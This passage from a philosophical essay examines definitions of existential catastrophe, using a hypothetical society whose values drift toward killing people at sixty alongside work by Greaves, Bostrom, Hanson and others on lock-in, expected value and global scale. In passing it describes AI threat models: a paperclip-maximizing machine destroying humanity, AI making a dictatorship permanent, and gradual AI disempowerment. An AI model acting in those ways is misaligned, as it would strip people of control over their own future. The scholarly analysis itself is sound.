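
Karnofsky adds that it may be easier for a society to fix its values than to reopen them. A society with open values can decide to fix them at any time, and a few years of fixed values may be enough to make them last indefinitely. This is a problem for anyone who expects drift to reverse itself eventually, because if everything with a steady chance of happening eventually happens, an open society will also eventually fix its values.

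Suppose that in the two-state world, each century of bad values carries a 0.1% chance that those values become self-protecting and can never change again. Any one bad period will probably end in recovery, which is ten times as likely. But the world keeps returning to bad values, and each time it again risks getting stuck with them. A world that starts out bad becomes permanently bad after 150,000 years on average. If good values have the same 0.1% chance of becoming permanent, the odds are roughly two to one that the world ends up stuck with bad ones, because it spends about twice as much time with them.

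### Drift that never settles

The future could also go badly even if no particular set of values lasts. In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a world that keeps going wrong as it changes.

Hanson thinks cultures stay suited to their circumstances as species do, through variety and selection. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which often faced war, famine and disease. When one of them drifted into harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. Those cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture that elites share worldwide. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die out. Meanwhile, the economy changes their circumstances faster than ever, and activists push for changes that have little to do with cultural survival. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural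 Drift argument*, a post about a talk he gave in 2024, traces the argument to his view that evolution between species has mattered more than evolution within them. On that view, plenty of innovation within one global culture is no substitute for having many cultures.

Some of this drift is random, but Hanson suggests that some is a predictable return to forager habits, which farming societies had suppressed. People travel more, take more leisure and are more promiscuous, and they work less, fight less, pray less and have fewer children. He thinks it plausible that world population and the economy will peak and decline, that innovation will then stop, and that small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, will take over within a few centuries. Such growth is arithmetically possible, since a group of 300,000 that doubled every twenty years would number about ten billion after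 three hundred years. But Hanson expects these groups to grow rich and peaceful in turn, form another global culture, and start drifting again.

Hanson's standard is whether a culture survives and multiplies, which is different from whether it is good. His list of forager habits includes democracy and less war. Hanson answers that people who want anything from their distant descendants need to have distant descendants. Even so, the selection he describes might never end the ceremony in the drift case. People rarely have children after sixty, so a culture that killed people at that age might grow as fast as any other. And if everyone on Earth shared its values, it would have no neighbours to replace it, unless some small group had kept apart.

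A world like Hanson's, where values never settle, can be bad most of the time without being stuck with a single set of bad values. Suppose people's values are redrawn at random every century from a hundred possible sets, only two of which are good. Whichever bad set people have now, there is a 99% chance that they will have a different set next century. The argument that values which drifted in will drift out is correct about each of the 98 bad sets, but the world is still bad 98% of the time.

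Whether anything is locked in here depends on the feature, as it did for the society that swings forever between boom and bust. Anyone who understood this world could predict that people's values ten thousand years from now will very probably be bad, but not which values they will be. Karnofsky calls a future of continuing, unpredictable change "true dynamism", and imagines that people might protect it by enforcing some diversity and even randomness. That would prevent any bad set of values from becoming permanent, but it would not help a world that loses good values as easily as bad ones. If people in the hundred-set world learned to keep good values, and lost them in only one century out of a hundred, they would have good values two thirds of the time without becoming any better at finding them.

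## How permanent the loss must be

On Bostrom's definition, a bad state that humanity survives is an existential catastrophe only if the damage is permanent. But the people in the drift case always have some chance of changing their minds, and the subjects of most dictators have some chance of overthrowing them. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out exactly the sort of thing its users want to prevent. But if they call it one and humanity then escapes, they have to say that a permanent loss turned out to be temporary.

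Cotton-Barratt and Ord solved this by measuring the loss in expected value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares this with three alternatives: extinction, loss of the value the future would actually have had, and loss of potential.

Extinction is the simplest standard. Greaves restricts it to premature extinction, since nobody can survive the eventual heat death of the universe, and she counts any intelligent, sentient descendants as humanity, wherever they live. But this standard can date the catastrophe too late. In another of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples, an inescapable regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, even though there was little left to lose by then. The drifted world would likewise have no existential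 catastrophe until an asteroid hit it.

### Loss of actual value

A broader definition counts any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future as an existential catastrophe. Greaves measures that value relative to immediate, painless extinction. If the whole future is worth 1,080 with humanity in it and 1,000 without, because distant aliens will have good lives either way, then humanity's future is worth 80.

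On this definition, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on what happens afterwards. If a dictatorship that looked permanent collapses after ten years, its rise was never an existential catastrophe. People living under such a dictatorship can't be sure whether its rise was one, but they can estimate how likely that is. Preventing a takeover that would probably last still reduces existential risk.

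Judging events by their results also has some odd implications. Greaves imagines that helping someone across the road slightly changes which people later exist, and leads a century later to a permanent dictatorship. Helping that person was then an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads, because refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster. In the drift case, the catastrophe might similarly be the first time a family skipped a visit to a grandmother.

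Counting only harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami, would exclude the road crossing. It would also exclude standard examples such as a permanent dictatorship, because almost all of the harm comes in the centuries after the takeover. Counting only losses that were reasonably predictable would exclude the road crossing too, but Greaves thinks that anyone who goes this far might as well use expected value.

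### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value." Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth nothing. If the regime takes over and leaves a 10% chance of escape, expected value falls from 100 to 10. The takeover is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If the regime then closes off the escape, expected value falls from 10 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 10 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an existential eucatastrophe.

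Greaves makes the definition more exact. Let *EV* be the expected value of the future on the evidence available now, *EV*<sub>C</sub> its expected value if event *C* happens, and *EV*<sub>X</sub> its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*EV* − *EV*<sub>C</sub> > *α*(*EV* − *EV*<sub>X</sub>)

The expected loss from *C* must be more than a fraction *α* of the expected loss from extinction. Greaves says that *α* could be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable, and she accepts the vagueness because the concept itself is vague. The choice matters if, for example, the future is worth 1,080 now, 1,010 after a takeover and 1,000 after extinction. The takeover would then lose 70 of the 80 that extinction would lose, or 87.5%, so it is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. Forethought uses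 the term for a "near-total loss of value", which is closer to the stricter threshold.

The comparison with extinction works only if extinction would be enormously bad, as Greaves acknowledges. Some people doubt this, for instance because they think humans do more harm to other animals than good to themselves. If extinction would destroy almost no value, the right-hand side of the formula is close to zero, and even a trivial loss counts as an existential catastrophe. People with such views would need a different benchmark.

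Expected value can also depend heavily on unlikely futures. Suppose there is a 99% chance of an ordinary future worth 100 and a 1% chance that humanity settles the galaxy, which would be worth a million. The expected value is about 10,100. If people's values drift toward a mild distaste for space travel, and they are then certain to stay on Earth, the expected value falls to 100. That is a 99% loss, although there was a 99% chance they would have stayed anyway. Someone who cares about expected value will accept this result, since a small chance of something ten thousand times better is worth a great deal, but few people would call the drift a catastrophe without doing the calculation.

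### Loss of potential

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of potential. Greaves considers what "potential" could mean and concludes that it is either unsuitable or equivalent to expected value.

Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects with the example of a worldwide dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship is worth 0, the best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover. Potential in this sense hasn't fallen, but the expected value of the future has fallen from 100 to about 1.

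If "possible" is taken literally, the best possible future might never get worse. Greaves points out that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. Counting only realistic futures would exclude such cases, but Greaves answers that whether a future is realistic depends on how probable it is. If probabilities matter, weighing every future by its probability is more natural than sorting futures into possible and impossible.

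Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can, an idea Ord mentions in a note to his book. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because people won't act well. The drift case is a clear example. If everyone did the best they could, they would cancel the ceremonies tomorrow, so their potential in this sense is almost intact.

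Greaves's argument seems right for measuring a loss. The people in the drift case really are free to stop, but if they are almost certain never to do so, their freedom doesn't make the loss any smaller. It does affect how much we should blame them for the killing.

### Permanence as a separate condition

An event can destroy much expected value without doing lasting damage. In another of Greaves's cases, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century and tortures them all. The number of victims exceeds the expected number of people who will live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

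If the rest of the future is worth 100 and the torture is worth −95, the sadist has destroyed 95% of the expected value, which passes even the 90% threshold. But someone in 2201 can look forward to a future as good as the one their ancestors expected. Greaves thinks the case is unrealistic, and that we might want to exclude it to concentrate on the disasters people actually worry about, which all lower the value of the whole future. Her preferred definition therefore also requires the loss of expected value to be permanent.

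Greaves explains in a note that "permanent" has two meanings here. If we always count value from the 2020s onward, the sadist's damage is permanent, because nothing later can undo the torture. If we instead measure the loss at each later date, counting only the value still to come, the damage ends in 2200, and only in this sense does the condition exclude the sadist.

Adding the condition could bring back the problem that expected value was supposed to solve. If people happen to escape from the dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, the value still to come recovers, and the loss seems never to have been permanent. One way to avoid this is to judge permanence in advance too, by estimating at the time of the takeover how much value will be missing, on average, from each later part of the future. For the sadist, nothing is missing after 2200, while for the dictatorship about 99% is missing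 however far ahead one looks. A lucky escape later does not change what the expected loss was at the time of the takeover.

### What a chance of escape is worth

The dictatorship Greaves describes has a 1% chance of ever ending. That is much worse than a 1% chance of ending in each century. Spread over 10,000 centuries, or a million years, a 1% total chance is only about one in a million per century.

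Suppose that a bad state destroys all value while it lasts, that every century counts equally, and that recovery is complete and final. Suppose also that people would otherwise have had 10,000 good centuries. If the escape chance is *p* per century, the first century is certainly bad, the second is bad with probability 1 − *p*, the third with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of bad centuries, and dividing by the total number of centuries, *n*, gives the share of value lost:

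(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>) / (*np*)

| Escape chance per century | Chance of never escaping in a million years | Share of expected value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Practically zero | 1% |
| 0.1% | Less than 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.016% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.002% | 82% | 91% |
| 0.001% | 90% | 95% |

If the chance of escape is 1% per century, the bad state lasts ten thousand years on average, about twice as long as people have had writing. The loss is still only 1%. If the drift case is like this, the killing goes on for three or four hundred generations, but the case is not an existential catastrophe on any of Greaves's thresholds.

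At an escape rate of 0.016%, humanity loses half the value of its future even though it has an 80% chance of eventually escaping. Without a separate condition of permanence, a bad state that will probably end can therefore count as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. The condition requires at least half the value to be missing even from the last century, so the escape rate has to be below about 0.007%. At the 90% threshold, it has to be below about 0.001%.

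These results depend on the assumptions. The next table keeps the escape chance at 1% per century and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Share of expected value lost |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A bad century is as bad as a good century is good | 2% |
| The bad state keeps half the normal value | 0.5% |
| Each century is worth more than the last, in proportion to its number | 0.02% |
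| The future lasts 100 centuries instead of 10,000 | 63% |
| Humanity has a 1% chance of extinction in every century, with no other limit on how long it lasts | 50% |
| Recovery restores only half the normal value | 50% |
| The escape chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% | 48% |

The length of the future matters most in the first calculation, because the loss depends on how long the bad state lasts compared with the time available. A future of ten thousand years leaves little time to recover. A steady risk of extinction has a similar effect, since people may die out before they recover. Someone who expects humanity to last for billions of years should therefore worry less about a bad state with a given chance of escape than someone who expects ten thousand years, although the first person has far more value to lose.

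An incomplete recovery can cause a greater loss than the bad period itself. If people give up the ceremony but never regain much concern for one another, most of the loss comes after the killing has stopped.

Averaging uncertain escape chances is also misleading. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%, the average is about 0.5%, and an escape chance of 0.5% would mean a loss of only 2%. But the expected loss is 48%, nearly all of it from the possibility that escape is very unlikely. Nobody knows the escape chance in the drift case, and it might be very low if people's values lead them to resist changing those values. Even a modest probability that the chance is very low is enough to make the expected loss large.

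Two of the changes could keep the drifted world from counting as an existential catastrophe. If half its value survives, the loss cannot exceed 50%, however long the state lasts. The loss could also be smaller than calculated if the bad state is not worldwide, because people living elsewhere could keep some of the value.

Recovery might not be final either. The previous section described a world that has a 2% chance per century of turning bad when it is good, and a 1% chance of turning good when it is bad. Entering a bad period there reduces the expected remaining value by only about 1%, because good periods don't last anyway. But over a million years, that world loses about two thirds of the value it would have had if it had stayed good. If it has suffered an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe was whatever made its good values so fragile, not any single bad period.

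### Causing a loss and discovering one

Expected value depends on what people know, so it can fall simply because they learn something. Greaves illustrates this with a case she calls secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and people organize a resistance, hoping to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows.

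Suppose the public thinks the regime has a 20% chance of being permanent, and the future is worth 0 if the regime is permanent and 100 if it isn't. The expected value of the future on the public's evidence is 80. If people then find proof that the regime is permanent, the expected value falls to 0. On one reading of Greaves's formula, the discovery is therefore an existential catastrophe, even though people only learned of a loss that had already happened.

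On this reading, *EV*<sub>C</sub> is the value one should expect after learning that *C* has happened, which probability theorists call conditioning on *C*. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, in which one considers what *C* would bring about. Finding proof that the regime is permanent wouldn't make it permanent, so under imaging the chance of permanence stays at 20% and the expected value at 80. The takeover still counts as a catastrophe, because it changed the future.

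Greaves admits that one could accept the other reading. People who did so wouldn't waste effort on avoiding bad news, because they can't make bad news less likely without making good news less likely too. Still, it seems better to distinguish a disaster from evidence of it. If a woman in the drift case came to see the ceremony as murder, she would be discovering a loss that began centuries before she was born. Her discovery might even raise the expected value of the future, if she could persuade other people.

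A definition based on evidence has trouble with disasters everyone knows about. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and someone asks in 2023 whether it was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing it happened changes nothing. Greaves suggests using the evidence people had before it happened. That works well for a coup, but with drift it is harder to say which date counts as "before".

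Objective chances avoid both difficulties. An objective chance is the probability that a good account of how societies work would assign to an outcome, whatever anyone believes. Greaves mentions President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. In the secret lock-in case, the chance of recovery drops sharply at the takeover, and the later discovery doesn't lower it further. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves still leans toward probabilities based on evidence, because psychology, economics and biology might each give a different chance and it's unclear which to use.

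### Disasters that build up

Many discussions of existential risk focus on a sudden disaster. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls the AI version the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event either kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects beyond recovery. The standard example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligent machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity to make more.

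Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The decisive version involves a single machine that can reach every important part of society with nothing to slow it down. In the accumulative one, different AI systems each damage particular parts, such as elections or the job market. As the damage spreads and combines, society becomes less able to correct its mistakes.

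In her scenario, set in 2040, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. None of this threatens human survival by itself. Then a cyberattack blacks out three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that nobody trusts fail to coordinate a response while regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

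An obvious objection is that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that societies are now far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The scenario requires damage that is both global and permanent. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread around the world, but economies and supply chains recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent.

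Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as calling an existential catastrophe "a single decisive event". But Ord's example of slow climate change shows that a decisive event can be gradual. Kasirzadeh's own scenario also has a decisive moment, the blackout, which follows years of preparation.

The drift case therefore fits neither hypothesis. Nothing sudden happens, and nothing collapses. Power stations, courts and schools may work better than ever while people's values get worse. Gradual disempowerment by AI is a closer comparison, since it also needs no acute disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider such disempowerment existential only once the loss of influence is permanent and people have no realistic means of restoring it.

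This suggests dating a gradual catastrophe to the time when the last realistic means of recovery disappears. In the drift case, however, people never lose the means, because they could vote to abolish the ceremony or stay at home. If the catastrophe has a date, it is when people became so unlikely to want to do either that expected value had fallen far enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

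### When drift becomes a catastrophe

Greaves uses objective chances to define a catastrophe without naming an event. An existential catastrophe happens between two dates if the expected value at the later date is lower by a large enough fraction of what was at stake at the earlier one. This suits drift well because we can compare 2100 with 2900 without deciding what went wrong in between.

Suppose each generation's change in values removes 3% of the remaining expected value. After 23 generations, half of the original value is gone, and after 76 generations, 90% is gone. The loss over the whole period is clearly a catastrophe, but we would never find it by checking one generation at a time, because no single generation's loss comes near either threshold.

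But considering the whole period doesn't give the catastrophe a unique date. Any stretch of 23 generations loses half the value that existed at its start, so generations 1 to 23 suffer an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, and so do generations 10 to 32 and 24 to 46. We could date the catastrophe to the 23rd generation, when half the original value is gone, but that date depends on our choice to start counting from the first.

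Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses a related difficulty in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. A rule that tells people to be cautious when a serious harm is likely enough may never apply to any single decision about AI, because each decision adds only a little risk. The threshold is also vague, so even to someone who knows it is close, one more step won't seem to cross it. She compares this to banks running down their reserves before the financial crisis, when nobody noticed or corrected the gradual loss of resilience. Families in the drift case face a more severe version of the problem. Each generation visits the old only slightly less often than the one before, and people judge the change by values that have already drifted.

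The catastrophe could also happen without anyone recognizing it. Convergence Analysis quotes a similar remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about a world that gradually slips out of human control, where there may be no single point when people agree that things have gone wrong. People could disagree about when the loss happened and still agree that it is enormous.

Drift that was bound to happen is not lock-in on the uncertainty definition, and it is not a catastrophe on the expected-value definition either. Expected value already reflects whatever is likely, so it was low before the drift began and the drift barely reduces it. Greaves makes the general point that an outcome that was already almost certain does not count as an existential catastrophe when it comes about. For the same reason, each of the steady 3% losses above must have been worse than a well-informed observer expected.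 The same ceremonies could therefore be an existential catastrophe if they had been unlikely but not if they had been almost certain, although they would be just as bad for the people killed in either case.

Another question is what counts as an event. Greaves suggests that building the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is naturally seen as an event, while never building one is not. One might therefore call the settlement an existential eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about a planet where life could have arisen but never did. They find it clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

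The drift is an event, even if it takes centuries, but the failure to recover from it may not be. Suppose the drift left people with a good chance of recovering within a few centuries, so that little expected value was lost at first, but they never recovered. Most of the loss then comes from the recovery not happening. Greaves allows that an event that makes a good outcome much less likely could still qualify as an existential catastrophe. In the drift case, that event might be the death of the last person who remembered sixty-year-olds growing old, if people were much less likely to recover once nobody could tell them what it had been like.

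## What global scale adds

If the drift in values had been confined to one continent, people there would still kill their parents at sixty, while people elsewhere would grow old. The killings would be just as bad for the victims. But Bostrom would not call this an existential catastrophe, because the rest of humanity could still have a good future.

### Bostrom's grid

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom expanded his earlier classification of dangers into a grid of scope and severity, with his own examples. A harm is imperceptible if people barely notice it, endurable if it does significant damage without completely ruining their quality of life, and crushing if it kills them or drastically and permanently reduces their quality of life.

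| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (one person) | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local (a region or group) | One more car in traffic | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global (all or much of humanity) | Warming of 0.01 degrees | Thinner ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational (many generations) | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
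| Pan-generational (almost all future generations) | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risks |

For a given probability, a risk is more serious the closer it is to the bottom right.

A risk has to be extreme in both scope and severity to count as existential. If a disaster destroyed humanity's cultural heritage, every later generation would be poorer, but people could still live well. Ageing is crushing because it kills almost everyone who doesn't die of something else first, and no generation so far has escaped it. Bostrom still puts it one row above the bottom, presumably because medicine might one day end it.

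To explain why the future matters so much, Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although most people think it is smaller. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more, but those 80 million could have rebuilt civilization on a planet that will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years.

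The grid is less helpful for lasting bad states. Its scale of scope combines how many people are affected at one time with how many generations are affected. A country that stayed miserable forever fits no row, because it would be local in the first respect and pan-generational in the second. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as crushing in severity, even with technology somewhat above today's level, where people might live better than we do. So "crushing" has to include falling far short of the lives people could have had.

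### More is lost, and it lasts longer

A worldwide bad state is worse than a regional one partly because it ruins more lives. It is also likely to last longer, because there is nobody outside it to end it.

North Korea has been a dictatorship since 1948, and the Kim family has handed down power twice. About 26 million people live there, roughly 0.3% of humanity. If life there became permanently worthless and the country kept the same share of the world's population, humanity would lose about 0.3% of the value of its future.

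A global version would have no South Korea, and so no rival that could defeat it, no refuge for people who escape (more than 30,000 North Koreans have reached the South), and no example of how much better Koreans can live. Caplan's account of why totalitarian regimes softened relied on rivals and examples, and a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy applies that account to a global regime. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasizes that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". The ability to leave matters even to those who stay, because a government that can lose its workers and taxpayers has a reason to treat them better. Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), concluded that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government."

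But the North Korean regime has survived for nearly eighty years next to South Korea, which is a rival, a refuge for defectors and an example of a different system. Outsiders have also helped it survive. China trades with it and protects it, and the American threat gives its rulers an excuse for the hardship they impose. A world regime would have neither a patron nor a foreign enemy to blame. On balance, removing the outside world should make a bad state last longer, though possibly by less than the argument suggests.

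Global scale increases both the number of people a bad state affects and how long it lasts, and these effects multiply. Suppose a bad state has a 1% chance per century of ending from within, and a 10% chance per century of ending through outside influence as long as better societies exist. If it covers a tenth of humanity, it lasts about nine centuries on average. If it covers everyone, only the 1% chance remains, and it lasts about a hundred centuries on average. The worldwide state affects ten times as many people for about eleven times as long, so it does about 110 times as much damage.

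What people lose by having no outsiders depends on the kind of dystopia. Refuges matter most where many people want to leave. In the drift case hardly anyone does, so people would gain more from seeing an example of another way to live. If the ceremony existed on only one continent, travellers from there would meet seventy-year-olds teaching their grandchildren to fish, and might wonder why their own parents had to die. Foreigners would also ask them to justify the ceremony. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against opponents, which a world dictator would never have to do. The people in the drift case wouldn't have to either, once everyone agreed with them.

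### How much of the future has to be bad

A simple formula shows how far badness can make up for limited reach. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, with invented numbers, and does not come from any of these writers:

expected loss = share of the future affected × chance that the bad state lasts × fraction of value lost there

Suppose a good future would be worth 100 in total. A region that becomes worthless loses 100% of its share of that value. A region that becomes twice as bad as it would have been good loses 300% of its share, because a share of 10, for example, falls to −20.

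| Share of the future affected | Condition of that share | Chance that it lasts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Worthless | 95% | 28.5% |
| 100% | Worthless | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | Twice as bad as the alternative is good | 95% | 85.5% |
| 30% | Twice as bad as the alternative is good | 30% | 27% |

A bad state can destroy most of the future's value without covering most of the future, but only if it is worse than nothing. In the third row, if the bad state lasts, the good 70% of the future is worth 70 and the bad 30% is worth −60. The total is 10, hardly better than painless extinction. That is an existential catastrophe if losing half the expected value is enough, but not if the threshold is 90%. A region ten times as bad as the alternative is good would need to cover only about 5% of the future to pass the 50% threshold.

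Bostrom mentions in a note that his grid could be extended to "hellish" severity, for conditions much worse than death, but he does not explore the idea. Other writers call such futures "s-risks," which an article on the news site Annabaa (2020) defines as "suffering on an astronomical scale," vastly more than there has ever been on Earth. This definition depends on the total amount of suffering, so a small part of a large enough civilization could meet it while almost everyone else lived well.

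The formula assumes that happiness in one place can make up for misery in another. Some people reject this, particularly those who think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. They would judge the third row more harshly, so they have even less reason to insist on global reach.

It also assumes that the good regions are unaffected. Bostrom points out that even if war never breaks out, the threat of it can lead to a great deal of wasteful spending on weapons and prevent useful cooperation. If living beside the worthless 30% reduced the value of everyone else's lives by a tenth, the loss in the first row would rise from 28.5% to about 35%.

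The least realistic assumption is that a regional state is as likely to last as a worldwide one. In the fourth row, outsiders reduce its chance of lasting to 30%, and the loss falls to 27%, although the region is as terrible as before. So anyone who thinks a regional state could be an existential catastrophe has to explain why the other 70% of humanity never ends it. Perhaps they cannot reach it. Or perhaps they can but don't care, in which case something may be wrong with their values as well.

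### Different societies with the same fault

A wrong can be worldwide without a world government. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three superstates divide most of the world and fight endlessly, but they are so alike that none would free another's people by conquering them.

It also doesn't require a uniform culture. Democracies and dictatorships, rich countries and poor ones, and people of most religions keep farm animals in conditions that many philosophers condemn. If those philosophers are right, these societies share a moral fault that counting the world's languages, faiths and constitutions would not reveal. Bostrom similarly suggests that if helping suffering wild animals is important enough, a technologically mature civilization that never did so could count as a flawed realization of humanity's potential.

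The drifted world could be just as diverse. One country might kill people at sixty to honour them, another to save money, and a third because its priests say the soul spoils with age. Their music, laws and food might have nothing in common. This variety wouldn't protect the people being killed, but it could make the practice less likely to last. If two hundred societies each had an independent 1% chance of giving it up in a given century, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did, and the others could then consider its example. If the same films, fashions and economic pressures shaped all two hundred, they might change together or not at all, and the chance that any gave it up could be as low as 1%.

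Having different reasons for the practice also has a disadvantage. An argument that convinced the thrifty country that killing the old saves no money would not persuade the other two to stop.

### From one region to the whole world

Conquest is the obvious way for a local state to become global, but no earlier totalitarian state came close to the dominance it would have needed, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours.

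A country might gain that dominance by growing faster than its rivals. Two countries that both grow by 3% a year keep the same relative size. But MacAskill expects that rapid automation could make growth speed up as economies get larger, so that a small lead becomes decisive. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and the leader starts at 10% a year while a rival that is 9% smaller starts at 9.1%. The leader is twice the rival's size after nine years and eleven times its size after 9.9 years. No real economy could follow this pattern for long, but a few years might be enough for the leader to become dominant. If AI had already secured the leader's regime at home, the regime could spread its values everywhere.

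Countries might also form a world government voluntarily and later lose control of it. 80,000 Hours reports Caplan's worry that threats such as climate change or engineered pandemics could encourage countries to form unions that favour surveillance. Fascist and communist movements also told people that only great sacrifices could save them from a grave danger. Bostrom is more hopeful about political integration, which has progressed from bands to chiefdoms, states and now international organizations, and he thinks some future dangers may require every country to cooperate. Both could be right, since the powers a world government would use against these dangers would also let it oppress people.

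Value drift can spread without any government, through migration, marriage, entertainment and imitation of the successful. If the continent with the ceremony became rich partly because it spent nothing on its old people, its neighbours might copy its economic policies first and its feelings about the old later. Conquest gives people a clearer reason to resist, and a clearer time to start, than this gradual copying does.

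### What "global" means once people leave Earth

Bostrom uses "global" to mean the whole human population or a large part of it. If people settled other star systems, a dystopia that covered all of Earth could be local. Bostrom notes that once there are many self-sustaining colonies, no disaster confined to one planet can eliminate humanity. Earth would also be a tiny share of what was at stake. He estimates that a civilization starting from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain.

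Settlement can limit the damage from drift only if it comes first. If the whole Earth adopts the ceremony before anyone leaves, the settlers take it with them. Suppose instead that a hundred equally large colonies are founded first, and each has an independent 30% chance of drifting permanently into something worthless. About thirty will, and there is practically no chance that more than half will. The expected loss is 30%, the same as for a single world with a 30% chance of that fate. Dispersal almost rules out losing everything, but it does not reduce the expected loss unless the good colonies can help the bad ones.

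Distance might prevent them from helping. MacAskill thinks star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever holds one could keep it indefinitely. The first division of space would then matter enormously, whether people claimed systems by arriving first or bought them at auction. He also thinks the division could happen quickly, because launching small craft to every star system in the Milky Way might take only a few hours of the Sun's energy output.

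A bad state in such a world could have many better neighbours and still be as secure as one that ruled everybody. Its people could learn about better societies by radio, but armies could not reach it and refugees might have nowhere they could afford to go. This makes the third row of the table more plausible than it would be on one planet, where a permanently hellish 30% would have to hold out against everyone else. Settlement could also cause other losses. Bostrom worries that humanity might split into factions that could never reunite, and that colonists racing one another might burn up resources everyone could have used.

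### Whether the scale belittles genocide

Bostrom's grid puts genocide in the local row, three rows above existential risk. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that this ranking is callous and comes close to rationalizing what oppressed peoples have suffered. The chapter quotes Bostrom (2002), who wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life." It also criticizes the population graph in his 2013 paper, where the Holocaust is barely visible.

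The complaint is partly about whose experience counts. The chapter cites Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. Many see themselves as living after an apocalypse. A March 2020 search of one academic database found 7,166 papers on genocide and 100 on human extinction, and the chapter criticizes existential risk researchers for ignoring the genocide literature.

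The chapter also argues that genocide meets Bostrom's own definition. Its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth forever and remake the rest by their own rules, which would permanently limit what humanity could become. The chapter draws on Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories where totalitarian regimes tested changes to human nature.

Bostrom can partly answer the charge of callousness. He wrote in 2002 that calling a risk endurable for humanity does not make it acceptable, and that a short-lived Nazi-style Reich could still be terminal for the groups it persecuted. The later grid puts genocide in the same column as existential risk, so the two differ only in how much of humanity they affect. Scope also doesn't measure how wrong an act is, since guilt isn't proportional to the number of victims. Bostrom remarks in a note that killing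 everyone would at least be impartial, whereas genocide is often racist.

This does not excuse the passage about ripples, which claims that the worst disasters so far have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering. The definition of existential risk does not need that claim, and it is a strange thing to say about two world wars. The maxipok rule has a similar problem, because it classes a century of genocides as an "OK outcome" if humanity's long-term prospects survive. Bostrom allows for other moral ends, and anyone who uses the rule needs them to explain why preventing genocide matters in itself.

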